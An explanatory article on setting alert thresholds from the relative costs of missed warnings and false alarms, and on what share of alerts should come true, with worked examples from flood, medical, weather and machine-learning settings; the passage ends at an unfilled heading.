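# Alert Cutoffs When Missed Warnings Cost More Than False Alarms, and the Share of Alerts That Should Come True

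## How the costs of misses and false alarms set a cutoff

An early-warning system turns a forecast into an alert. The forecast is a probability, such as a 15% chance that a river floods tomorrow or a 4% chance that a hospital patient develops sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) overnight. The alert is a yes or a no, because a road crew either closes the road or leaves it open. Someone therefore has to choose a cutoff, or alert threshold, and the alert goes out when the probability is at or above it. Weather services, hospitals, bank supervisors and aid agencies all face this choice. The cost-loss model from decision theory covers the simplest version, in which the costs of misses and false alarms determine the cutoff.

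In an invented example, a river town's forecaster puts the chance of a flood tomorrow at 15%. If the forecaster sends an alert, the town spends €10,000 closing the riverside road and moving goods out of ground floors. If the flood comes and nobody has moved anything, the damage is €100,000. Alerting is cheaper on average even though the flood probably won't come, because not alerting would cost an average of 15% of €100,000, or €15,000. At a forecast of 5%, not alerting would cost an average of only €5,000, so the town would do better to leave the goods where they are.

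### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Each forecast day has one of four outcomes. An alert followed by a flood is a hit, an alert with no flood is a false alarm, a flood with no alert is a miss, and a day with neither is a correct silence. Suppose the forecaster has kept records for 1,000 days.

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 hits | 70 false alarms | 100 |
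| No alert | 20 misses | 880 correct silences | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Most of the vocabulary of warning systems consists of ratios between these cells, and different professions use different names for the same ratio.

| Measure | Definition | In these records | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | floods ÷ all days | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% | |
| Recall | hits ÷ floods | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% | probability of detection, hit rate, sensitivity |
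| Verification rate | hits ÷ alerts | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% | precision, positive predictive value, success ratio |
| False alarm ratio | false alarms ÷ alerts | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% | |
| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ days without a flood | 70 ÷ 950 = 7.4% | probability of false detection |

The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate are easy to confuse. In *Optimization of Warning Systems based on Economic Criteria*, a report for the Swiss weather service, Ambühl (2008) argued that the false alarm rate matters to the user of the warnings, since it measures how often protective action interrupts business in fair weather. The false alarm ratio matters to the issuer, as a measure of the quality of the service. The two can differ widely when events are rare. Adding 9,000 dry days without alerts to the town's records lowers the false alarm rate to 0.7% but leaves the false alarm ratio at 70%.

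Calibration is a property of the probabilities themselves, and the two-by-two table cannot reveal it. Forecasts are calibrated when events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking this means sorting the days by forecast probability and counting floods in each group. The town's records are tidier than any real ones would be:

| Forecast probability | Days | Floods |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 |
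| 2% | 300 | 6 |
| 9% | 100 | 9 |
| 12% | 50 | 6 |
| 40% | 30 | 12 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 |

The forecaster alerted on the 100 days in the bottom three rows, so the cutoff lay somewhere between 9% and 12%.

The town can't set a good cutoff just by aiming for good values of recall and the false alarm ratio while ignoring costs. As *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts based on fixed risk measures* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) explains, a forecaster maximises recall by always warning and minimises the false alarm ratio by never warning, so the pair gives no clear instruction. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where the three worked, set yearly regional targets for fire-weather warnings of at least 70% recall and a false alarm ratio of at most 40%. Late in the reporting year, a forecaster may have recall comfortably above 70% but too many false alarms.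 The best way to meet the targets is then to warn only when a fire-weather event is nearly certain, even though the danger to the public is the same as it was at the start of the year.

### From costs to a cutoff

Write C for the cost of protecting, L for the loss from an event that finds people unprotected, and p for the forecast probability. An alert costs C whether or not the event comes. Silence costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so pL on average. Alerting is cheaper when

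C < pL, that is, when p > C/L.

In the river town, C/L is 10,000/100,000, so the cutoff is 10%. At exactly 10%, alerting and not alerting have the same expected cost, and the convention here is to alert. The model applies only when C is smaller than L, because if protecting costs more than the damage, no probability justifies it.

The same cutoff comes out of a different kind of bookkeeping, one that charges only for mistakes. On a dry day the best choice was silence, at no cost, so a false alarm costs the C that the town wasted. On a flood day the best choice was protection, at cost C, and the town lost L instead. The miss therefore costs L − C, because even a perfect forecaster would have had the town spend C that day. Silence risks a miss with probability p, and an alert risks a false alarm with probability 1 − p. The forecaster should alert when

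p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm),

which rearranges to

p > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Substituting C and L − C into that fraction gives C/(C + L − C), which simplifies to C/L, so the two forms agree. For the river town, a false alarm costs €10,000 and a miss €90,000, a cost ratio of 9 to 1, so the cutoff is 10/(10 + 90), or 10% again. Taggart and colleagues present the two ways of counting costs as an expense table and a regret table, and note that the difference between them depends only on the weather, which no alert can change.

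Over the 1,000 days of records, the 10% cutoff cost the town €3 million, with €1 million spent on 100 alerts and €2 million lost to 20 unprotected floods. Counting only mistakes gives 70 × €10,000 plus 20 × €90,000, or €2.5 million. The remaining €0.5 million is the cost of protecting against all 50 floods, which the town would have paid even with perfect forecasts. Alerting at 9% as well would have added €1 million of protection and prevented €0.9 million of damage. Not alerting at 12% would have saved €0.5 million of protection and allowed €0.6 million of damage. Either change would have raised the total to €3.1 million. A cutoff of 50%, which many people would pick by instinct, would have cost €4 million. The 10% cutoff is the lowest probability that justifies an alert, while the share of alerts that came true was 30%.

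A cost ratio of "10 to 1" gives different cutoffs depending on which costs it compares. If an unprotected event costs ten times as much as protecting, the cutoff is 1/10. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/11, or 9.1%. Confusing the two makes little difference here, but it can cause serious errors at other ratios. When the loss from an unprotected event (L) is twice the cost of protecting (C), the right cutoff is 50%, but using L instead of L − C as the cost of a miss gives 33%.

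Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warned about cost tables whose entries are measured from different baselines. His example is a well-known set of German loan data. Its cost table assigns 0 to refusing a borrower who would have defaulted and 1 to refusing one who would have repaid, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. Elkan is right that adding up the bank's money from such a table gives wrong totals, but the table still gives the right cutoff. If the bank loses 5 on a default and forgoes a profit of 1 by refusing a good loan, it should refuse when the chance of default exceeds one in six. This holds for either baseline because the cutoff depends only on the difference in cost between lending and refusing under each outcome. Elkan also showed that multiplying all the costs by the same positive number changes no decision, so a forecaster needs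 only the ratio of the two costs, not their amounts.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies the 1/11 cutoff to alerts that analysts in a security operations centre must either escalate for investigation or close. It assumes that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, which gives a cutoff of 1/11, or 9.1%. The paper simulated analysts' decisions on a public benchmark of network traffic. Using a logistic regression model's raw scores and a 50% cutoff, the simulated analysts missed 23,693 attacks and raised 12,959 false alarms. At 70% they missed 32,490 attacks. With recalibrated scores and the 9.1% cutoff, they missed 2,286 attacks and raised 20,396 false alarms, and the weighted cost fell from 249,889 to 43,256. With a random forest model, misses fell from 27,400 to 77.

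The cutoff alone does not explain those large drops, because the 9.1% condition also switched from raw to calibrated scores, and the weighted cost uses the same 10 to 1 ratio that set the cutoff. A sweep of the cutoff on calibrated scores alone is more informative, and there Chowdhury and Tanvir found that the cost was lowest close to 9.1% and rose rapidly above it. They report that the advantage held for cost ratios from 5 to 1 up to 20 to 1, which correspond to cutoffs from 17% down to 5%.

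### When protection prevents only part of the loss

Sandbags leak. Suppose that moving the goods saves €60,000 of the €100,000 and the town loses the other €40,000 whatever it does. Ambühl adds this residual loss to the model. Call it R. An alert now costs C + pR on average, silence still costs pL, and the cutoff becomes

C / (L − R).

For the town, the cutoff is 10/60, or 16.7%. Comparing the costs of the two mistakes gives the same answer. A flood costs €50,000 with an alert and €100,000 without one, so a miss costs an extra €50,000. A false alarm costs €10,000, and the ratio of 5 to 1 means a cutoff of one in six. If protection saved less than the €10,000 it costs, the town should never alert. The right cutoff therefore depends on what people can do with the warning. Better flood barriers, or enough notice to move more goods at the same price, would lower it even if the forecasts stayed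 the same.

Doctors often face this problem, since few treatments work completely. The medical version of the rule comes from Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. If B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not, the threshold is 1/(1 + B/H). This is the same fraction as before, with B as the cost of a miss and H as the cost of a false alarm.

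Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, rewrote the threshold as the harm a treatment does divided by the harm it prevents, both of which clinical trials report. If a drug seriously harms 2 patients in 100, the untreated disease seriously harms 20 in 100, and the drug prevents half of that harm, the threshold is 2/10, or 20%. If the drug prevented all of it, the threshold would be 10%. They also weighted the harms by the patient's values, so the threshold is twice as high for someone who minds the drug's harms twice as much as the disease's.

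They also warn against counting the same risk twice. The formula treats the probability and the loss as separate quantities, but doctors define some diseases by the event that treatment should prevent. In their main example, a recurrent blood clot, Djulbegovic and colleagues take the patient's predisposition as certain and set the threshold on the risk of the clot itself. The river town could make a similar mistake. If the forecast already gives the chance of a damaging flood, L has to be the damage such a flood does. Including harmless floods in the average would lower L for a possibility already reflected in the forecast.

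### More than one alert level

Many services issue graded alerts, and each level then needs its own cutoff. The general method is to work out the average loss under every level and issue the one with the smallest. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, built such a system for heavy rain in the English county of Devon, using the four colours of the UK Met Office. For an imagined typical user they combined the cost of protective action, which rises with the alert level, and the damage that remains, which falls with it. On a scale where the worst loss is 100, the totals are:

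| Alert level | Very low rain | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green (no alert) | 0 | 70 | 88 | 100 |
| Yellow | 4 | 38 | 46 | 52 |
| Amber | 12 | 28 | 31 | 34 |
| Red | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In a simplified case, a day will bring either very low or high rain, with probability p of high, and the only alerts are yellow and red. Issuing no alert costs 100p on average, yellow costs 4 + 48p, and red costs 25. Yellow costs less than no alert once p passes 4/52, or 7.7%, and red costs less than yellow once p passes 21/48, or 44%. Each cutoff is the extra cost of the stronger action divided by the extra damage it prevents. If amber is also allowed, it takes over from yellow at 31%, and the cutoff for red rises to 59% because red now has to improve on amber. The cutoff for the top level therefore depends on which levels are below it.

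Warning levels can also stand for different events, and then higher levels may have lower cutoffs. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, describe a fictitious town that issues a yellow warning for a river above 3 metres, orange above 4 and red above 6. They suppose that townspeople judge a miss to be as bad as a false alarm at 3 metres, three times as bad at 4 metres and four times as bad at 6. The cutoffs are therefore 50%, 25% and 20%, and the town issues the highest level whose cutoff is met. A 21% chance of a 6-metre flood would bring a red warning. Red needs less certainty here because the event is worse, whereas in the Devon table it needs more because people must do more in response to the same rain. In an earlier paper, Taggart and colleagues advised public services against using different cutoffs for different severities within one graded warning, and the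 2025 framework partly addresses the difficulties they raised.

Medicine also has a two-level scheme. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a "testing" threshold and a higher "test-treatment" threshold for the probability of disease. The doctor does nothing below the first, orders a test between the two, and treats without testing above the second. The test is like a yellow alert, a lesser response for the middle range of probabilities.

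### Where the rule came from and what it assumes

The rule appeared first in weather forecasting. Taggart and colleagues trace the cost-loss model to papers by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977, with later work by Richardson. Pauker and Kassirer brought the threshold into medicine, and Elkan's paper stated the rule in general form for machine learning, with a cost for each of the four outcomes. Elkan advised leaving the training data as they are, having the model estimate probabilities, and then applying the cost-based cutoff. Because this keeps the forecast separate from the decision, two users with different costs can share one forecast.

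The algebra is easy, and most of the difficulty is getting the numbers. Ambühl collected some published values of C/L: 2% to 5% for orchard owners, 1% to 12% for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. He also found that users often do not know their own ratio. Economou and colleagues call the loss table the hardest and most important part of the assessment. Their four-by-four table has sixteen entries, too many to ask anyone to supply, so they generated it from a formula with five adjustable parameters. The warnings were most sensitive to the cost-loss ratio.

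Anyone who uses a cutoff is assuming, knowingly or not, some ratio between how bad a miss is and how bad a false alarm is. The formula can be used in reverse to find that ratio. A cutoff of 50% treats a miss as equally bad, and a cutoff of 5% treats it as 19 times as bad. If a manager finds the implied ratio absurd, the cutoff is wrong.

The cutoff also depends on whose costs are used. Economou and colleagues wrote a second loss table for the forecaster, which measured embarrassment rather than damage and put a heavy penalty on a red warning on a dry day. On the either-or day above, this table would lead to a warning only once the chance of high rain reached 36%, compared with 7.7% for the user's table. Applied to the Devon forecasts, the forecaster's table never produced a red warning, while the user's table produced red for the three highest forecast categories. The Met Office's automated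 tool issued one red warning in the winter of 2013–14, which was closer to the forecaster's pattern than to the user's. Both tables are hypothetical, so this cannot prove that the Met Office warned too little, but it suggests that an agency that never writes down its users' costs may come to base its warnings on its own.

The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. Taggart and colleagues tested it on two years of daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. They assumed that a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, which gives a cutoff of 25%. The official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand, would have scored best with a cutoff of 34%, and an automated system would have scored best at 16%. The official forecasts were too high for heavy rain and the automated ones were too low. Moving the cutoff to 34% would have improved the official score by 7%. A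 cutoff copied from one forecasting system to another can therefore be wrong even when the costs are the same.

Finally, the model assumes that every alert sets off the same protection. A weak response alone does not change the cutoff. If only half the town acts on alerts, the town spends half as much and saves half as much, so the ratio is still 10%. The cutoff does rise if a false alarm today makes people less likely to act next time, because the false alarm then costs more than the wasted protection. If that lost trust cost the river town another €10,000, a false alarm would cost €20,000 against €90,000 for a miss, and the cutoff would rise from 10% to 18%.

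## What share of alerts should come true at a given cutoff

In the river town's records, a cutoff of about 10% went with a verification rate of 30%, because the verification rate is an average over all the alerts, including those for floods the forecaster thought likely. From the cutoff alone, a team can therefore work out only the minimum share of its alerts that should come true, which is the cutoff itself. If it also has the forecasts, it can calculate the share before any outcomes are known.

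### The average alert and the marginal alert

Suppose a team has made 1,000 calibrated forecasts, and a miss harms it nine times as much as a false alarm. Its cutoff is therefore 10%.

| Forecast probability | Forecasts | Expected events | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | no |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | no |
| 15% | 60 | 9 | yes |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | yes |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | yes |
| Total | 1,000 | 43 | 100 alerts |

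Of the 100 alerts, 9 + 12 + 9 = 30 should come true. This 30% is the expected verification rate, which is the average forecast probability among the alerts. Every alert has a probability of at least 10%, so the average is also at least 10%. It would be exactly 10% only if every alert were at the cutoff.

The marginal verification rate is the share that come true among the alerts that just reach the cutoff. For this team, those are the 60 forecasts of 15%, of which 9 should come true. This rate should not fall below the cutoff, because each alert should prevent at least as much expected loss as it causes. The forecasts of 90% far exceed that standard and raise the average, but they don't affect where the cutoff belongs. A team with forecasts at every percentage point would have a marginal rate of 10%. This team has none between 5% and 15%, so any cutoff in that gap produces the same 100 alerts.

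*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) proves that a calibrated model's average score among its alerts equals the chance that an alert comes true. Among alerts with a score of 15%, 15% come true, and likewise at every other score, so the overall share is the average of the scores. Besides calibration, the proof requires that the same score always lead to the same decision, as it does with a fixed cutoff. A forecaster who alerts on only some of the 15% cases, based on information the score leaves out, breaks this condition. If those judgments are good, the alerts will come true more often than their probabilities imply.

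Recall can be estimated from the same sums. The forecasts add up to 43 expected events, 30 of them among the alerts, so expected recall is 30/43, or 70%. This is an approximation because recall is a ratio of two uncertain counts, but in simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues, the average error was already below 0.1 percentage points with 100 cases.

They designed the method for models whose outcomes arrive late or cost too much to collect, and they tested it on eight public datasets where the outcomes were known. For each dataset, they trained a model and drew 1,000 batches of 500 cases. When the cases came from the same source as the training data, the estimated verification rate was off by an average of 0.06 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The error in a single batch could be much larger. On an unemployment dataset with a base rate of 3.4%, two standard deviations of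 the error came to 17 percentage points, which is unsurprising with only seven or eight alerts per batch.

### Four cutoffs compared

Counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 9, the invented team can expect the following from four different cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Alerts | Expected verification rate | Marginal verification rate | Expected recall | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
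| 3% | 200 | 17.5% | 5% | 81% | 165 | 8 | 237 |
| 10% | 100 | 30% | 15% | 70% | 70 | 13 | 187 |
| 30% | 40 | 52.5% | 40% | 49% | 19 | 22 | 217 |
| 50% | 10 | 90% | 90% | 21% | 1 | 34 | 307 |

The 10% cutoff has the lowest total cost. Lowering it to 3% adds 100 alerts, of which 5 avoid misses (worth 45 in total) and 95 are false alarms. Raising it to 30% avoids 51 false alarms but adds 9 misses (worth 81 in total). The cutoff with the highest share of alerts that come true has the highest total cost in the table. Requiring at least half of all alerts to come true would move the team to the 30% cutoff and raise its total cost by 16%.

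A target for the verification rate makes sense when the number of alerts is fixed. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decisions that stand alone from decisions that share a quota, such as a limited number of intensive-care beds. If the team has the staff to follow up only 40 alerts, it should send alerts for its 40 highest forecasts and expect 21 of them to come true. The paper shows that, under a quota, ranking models by verification rate gives the same order as ranking them by net benefit, because every model sends the same number of alerts. Without a quota, the team also has to choose how many alerts to send, and the two rankings can differ.

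### The same cutoff with a vaguer forecaster

Suppose a second team watches the same 1,000 cases but can't tell them apart as well. It gives 700 of them a 1% chance and the other 300 a 12% chance. These forecasts are also calibrated, and the expected number of events is still 43. With the same costs and 10% cutoff, this team sends 300 alerts, of which 36 should come true. Its expected verification rate is 12%, compared with 30% for the first team, and its expected recall is 84%.

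Both teams have the right cutoff, but the second has poorer information, so its total cost is 327 (264 false alarms and 7 misses) instead of 187. If it raised the cutoff to 15% because of its many false alarms, it would never alert, and its total cost would be 387. A low verification rate can therefore mean that the cutoff is too low and should be raised, or that the forecasts are vague and should be improved.

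Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Burst-Aware Early Warning Models for Capacity Stress under AI Workload Surges*, built a model to warn data-centre operators that demand is about to strain capacity. At a cutoff of 10%, the model had a recall of 91.4%, and 52.5% of its alerts came true. They chose the cutoff to secure a recall of at least 90%, not from a cost ratio, and they report no check of calibration, so the high share of alerts that came true may not mean the model's forecasts were sharp.

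Their scores do not appear to have been calibrated. They give 0.478 as the average precision of a random baseline. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) explains that average precision summarises the verification rate across all levels of recall, and that for a random ranking it roughly equals the base rate. So about 48% of the test periods were stressed. Given that base rate, the model must have alerted on about 83% of periods, and about 24% of the periods without an alert were stressed. Those periods all scored below 10%, so if the scores had been calibrated, fewer than 10% of them would have been stressed. If a miss cost nine times as much as a false alarm, the operators would have done better to alert in every period.

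Even this reading is uncertain, because the published figures do not all fit together. Yu and colleagues report that a logistic regression caught 97.7% of stressed periods with a verification rate of 8.3%, which is possible only if fewer than 9% of periods were stressed. The 52.5% therefore does not show what to expect from a 10% cutoff.

### When alerts are better than none

A warning system can also be so poor that its users would be better off without it. Suppose it sends A alerts, h of them come true, and there are E events in all. In the cost-loss model the alerts cost AC, and the events without an alert cost (E − h)L. Never alerting costs EL. The system is cheaper when

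AC + (E − h)L < EL, that is, when h/A > C/L.

The verification rate must be higher than the cost-loss ratio (C/L). This holds even if the forecasts are not calibrated, because the proof uses only the counts. By the same reasoning, beating a policy of alerting every time requires the share of events among the cases without an alert to be below C/L. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives both conditions in an equivalent form, using recall, the false alarm rate and the base rate.

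With costs of 9 to 1, C/L is 10%, so the first invented team easily passes both tests. Its alerts come true 30% of the time, and only 13 of its 900 silent cases (1.4%) turn into events. But all four cutoffs in the table pass the first test, even the wasteful one at 3%, where the verification rate is 17.5%. That cutoff passes because the 100 alerts at the top of the list come true often enough to offset another 100 that lose money. Break-even is a test of whether to have the system at all, so the team has to look at the marginal alerts to judge the cutoff.

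### Very rare events and very bad months

The break-even condition also limits how many alerts a system can send per event. Dividing both sides by the number of events shows that A/E must be less than recall divided by C/L. With C/L at 10% and recall at 50%, the system must send fewer than five alerts per event. Stephenson considers the limit as events become ever rarer, where the recall of forecasting systems usually goes to zero. The permitted number of alerts per event then goes to zero too, so for very rare events, a system that reduces average losses must send far fewer alerts than there are events.

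The condition requires a system to send fewer alerts than there are events only if its recall is below C/L, which at this cost ratio means it catches fewer than one event in ten.

A household or small council may be able to absorb its usual costs but be ruined by one bad month. Stephenson therefore compares the warning system that minimises the average loss with the one that minimises the 99th percentile of monthly losses, the level exceeded in only one month in a hundred. In his example, typical of a hazard such as freezing days, the event happens on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the loss from an unprotected event. He assumes a fixed level of forecasting skill, so a higher recall always means a higher false alarm rate. The average loss is lowest at a false alarm rate of 0.08 and the 99th percentile at 0.23. The other columns below follow from his assumptions, with the loss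 from one unprotected event as the unit.

| Aim | False alarm rate | Recall | Alerts per month | Verification rate | Marginal verification rate | Average monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.08 | 48% | 2.9 | 16% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Lowest 99th percentile | 0.23 | 75% | 7.4 | 10% | 3.5% | 0.99 |
| Never alert | 0 | 0% | 0 | none | none | 1.00 |

Extra alerts protect against the worst months because each one replaces a small chance of a large loss with a small, certain expense. But the cautious system costs almost as much on average as having no warnings at all, and its verification rate has fallen to about break-even. Its marginal rate of 3.5% corresponds to a cost ratio of about 27 to 1, so someone who fears the worst month behaves as if a miss were three times as bad as its monetary cost suggests.

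Stephenson also shows that the spread of losses shrinks relative to their average as the expected number of events grows, so the argument for extra caution is weaker for a national agency that pools losses over many towns than for a single town. His model treats days as independent, but he notes that runs of bad days, as in a heat wave, would generally widen the spread and strengthen the case for more alerts.

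### What miscalibration does to the prediction

The decision to alert and the expected verification rate both depend on calibration, but in different ways. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that the decision needs the probabilities to be right only at the cutoff. With a 10% cutoff, every alert decision is correct if cases scored above 10% really have more than a 10% chance and cases scored below it have less, even if the probabilities are otherwise wrong. For the expected verification rate to be right, the probabilities must be right on average across all the alerts.

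The overall verification rate can be the same whether or not a team needs to change its cutoff. Suppose the first invented team expects 30 of its 100 alerts to come true, but only 26 do. If the shortfall is in the forecasts of 90%, with 5 of 10 coming true instead of 9, the cutoff needs no change, because an event with a 50% chance still deserves an alert. If the shortfall is in the forecasts of 15%, with 5 of 60 coming true instead of 9, the team should stop sending those alerts. They come true only 8.3% of the time, and they cause 55 false alarms while preventing 5 misses, which together are as bad as 45 false alarms.

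Errors in forecasts below the cutoff don't affect the verification rate, but they make the recall estimate wrong. If the 800 forecasts of 1% should have been 2%, there will be 51 events instead of 43, so the same 30 hits give a recall of 59% instead of 70%.

Kivimäki and colleagues also found the link to calibration in their data. Across their datasets, calibration error had a correlation of 0.98 with the error in the estimated verification rate, but only 0.20 with the error in estimated recall. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that adjusting a model's probabilities only until they predict its accuracy correctly does not necessarily improve the estimates of other measures.

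### What a changed base rate does

The commonest way to lose calibration may be to use a model where the event is rarer or more frequent than in the data it learned from. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, give the standard formula. With base rate s, recall H and false alarm rate F,

verification rate = sH / (sH + (1 − s)F).

If H and F stay the same while events become rarer, there are fewer hits and slightly more false alarms, so the verification rate falls. Baygin and colleagues calculated that, with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the verification rate is 89% at a base rate of 50% and 0.8% at a base rate of 0.1%. *When "Benign" Is Unverified* (Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the search for malware in computer memory, where the verification rate falls from 69% at a base rate of 61%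 to 1.4% when 1% of machines are infected.

Suppose the invented team's base rate halves from 4.3% to 2.15% and the model goes on scoring cases as before. It will send about 87 alerts per 1,000 new cases. Its scores imply that 27% of those alerts should come true, but only 17% will. Flores and colleagues' correction multiplies each forecast's odds (the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event) by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones, a factor of 0.49 here. A forecast of 15% becomes 7.9%, 40% becomes 25% and 90% becomes 81%.

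The costs have not changed, so the cutoff is still 10%, but the group that used to score 15% now falls below it. The team now sends about 30 alerts and can expect 35% of them to come true. Its total cost falls from 130 to 118. The team could get the same result by leaving the scores uncorrected and raising the cutoff to 18.5%.

The correction assumes that events and non-events each look the way they used to, and that only their proportions have changed. This may be true of a disease during an epidemic. In other cases the base rate changes because conditions change, as when a dry winter brings fewer storms. A good model then gives fewer high forecasts without any correction, and its probabilities stay calibrated, so correcting them would make them miscalibrated.

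In tests by Kivimäki and colleagues, the base rate in the unemployment data rose from 3.4% to 5.2% in a new population, but calibration held, and the estimated verification rate was off by only 0.4 points on average. On data from ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform, the base rate fell from 69.5% to 43.7% and calibration failed badly. The model's scores implied that about 89% of its positive predictions would be right, but 51% were. Only a comparison with outcomes could have revealed this error.

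### F-beta scores and the costs they imply

Many model builders favour recall without ever naming a cost ratio. They use the F-beta score, which combines the verification rate V and recall R into one number between 0 and 1:

F-beta = (1 + β²)VR / (β²V + R).

The Fβ score weights precision and recall equally when β = 1, and a larger β gives recall more weight. For example, *Sparse Incident-Cluster Learning for 12-hour Port Flood Pre-warning in Digital-Twin Analytics* (2026) reports the F2 score of a port-flood model on the grounds that missed warnings are costly.

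Choosing the cutoff with the highest F-beta score implicitly sets a cost ratio. The score is (1 + β²)h / (A + β²E), where h is the number of alerts that came true, A is the number of alerts and E is the number of events. One more alert with probability p of coming true adds (1 + β²)p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score if (1 + β²)p is greater than the current score. The best cutoff is therefore the best achievable score divided by (1 + β²), which Chzhen (2019) proved for every β in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*. For F1, the best cutoff is half the best score, as *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) also shows, crediting the finding to Lipton and colleagues. A score can't exceed 1, so the F1 cutoff is never above 50% and the F2 cutoff is never above 20%.

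Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015) showed in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* that maximising F-beta weights a miss by 1 + β² − F* and a false alarm by F*, where F* is the best achievable score. The ratio of these weights depends on F*, which measures how well the event can be forecast, not how much harm it does.

The two invented teams face identical costs, yet F2 gives them different cutoffs. The sharper team's best F2 score is 0.55, so its cutoff is 11% and its implied cost ratio is about 8 to 1. The vaguer team's best score is 0.38, so its cutoff is 7.6% and its ratio is about 12 to 1. Both ratios happen to be close to the true ratio of 9 to 1, so F2 does no harm here. But F1 gives the sharper team a cutoff of 25%, as if a miss cost only three times as much as a false alarm, and this raises the total cost from 187 to 217.

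The damage grows with the cost ratio. Baygin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing a cutoff on constructed data in which a miss cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. They chose each cutoff on one set of 2,000 cases and applied it to another. Under the F1 rule, 70% of alerts came true, the highest share of the five, but the cost was also the highest, at 473.5 per 1,000 cases. The rule that minimised cost on the first set cost 279.5 on the second, and 43.5% of its alerts came true. Its cutoff was 0.353, whereas the cutoff for calibrated probabilities at 20 to 1 is 0.048, so the scores can't have been calibrated. Searching past data for the lowest-cost cutoff compensates for that, but as with the rainfall forecasts in New South Wales, the resulting cutoff suits only that system.

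As events become very rare, the cutoff that maximises F1 climbs towards the top of the model's scale until the system hardly ever alerts, according to a derivation in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025). The derivation leaves misses out of the F1 formula, but its conclusion holds under the correct formula as long as the highest scores are strong enough evidence of an event. Stephenson found that a fixed cost ratio also makes alerts scarce as events get rarer, but F1 changes the ratio. As the best achievable F1 falls towards zero, so does the probability at which F1 favours an alert, and a miss counts for more relative to a false alarm simply because the event has become harder to forecast.

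## Checking a cutoff as outcomes accumulate: a forecasting team's alerts

The hypothetical team from the previous section expects 30 of its 100 alerts to come true. The actual count will probably differ, and the team must judge whether the difference is due to chance or to a fault in its forecasts.

### How far the count can stray by chance

Each alert with probability p adds p to the expected number of hits and p(1 − p) to the variance, provided that the events are independent. For the 100 alerts the variance is

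60 × 0.15 × 0.85 + 30 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 15.75,

and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 4. If the forecasts are sound, the count will fall within two standard deviations of 30 about 95% of the time, so anything from 22 to 38 is unremarkable. A count of 20 or fewer would happen only about 1% of the time, and the team should then suspect its forecasts.

With ten alerts in the same proportions (six at 15%, three at 40% and one at 90%), the team expects 3 hits. The chance of no hits is 0.85⁶ × 0.6³ × 0.1, or 0.8%. The nine alerts below 90% would all be false alarms 8% of the time, and the alert at 90% makes the chance of no hits ten times smaller. A team that had recorded only the average of 30%, not the probability of each alert, would have put the chance of no hits at 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%.

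Outsiders may see only the counts. They can still put an interval around the true verification rate, for instance with the Wilson formula, which behaves well in small samples. If h of A alerts came true and v = h/A, the 95% interval is

(v + z²/2A ± z√(v(1 − v)/A + z²/4A²)) / (1 + z²/A), with z = 1.96.

If 30 of 100 alerts come true, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 22% to 40%. If 3 of 10 come true, it runs from 11% to 60%, so an outsider can learn very little from ten alerts, even when they perform exactly as forecast.

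How many alerts would reveal a real fault? Suppose the forecasts imply a verification rate of 30% and the true rate is 20%. A test that wrongly accuses sound forecasts 5% of the time and catches this fault 80% of the time needs

(1.96√(0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84√(0.2 × 0.8))² / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 153 alerts.

The team needs about 640 alerts to tell whether alerts come true 25% or 30% of the time. The formula treats every alert as a 30% forecast. If the team instead uses its actual probabilities, and all of them are 1.5 times as high as they should be, about 120 alerts are enough to tell 20% from 30%.

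These numbers apply only if the alerts are independent. A forecasting team tends to send several alerts about the same crisis, and they come true or fail together. If alerts arrive in groups of m and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The unremarkable range for the 100 alerts then widens to between 16 and 44, and the figure of 153 alerts rises to about 460.

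### Recall and the misses nobody recorded

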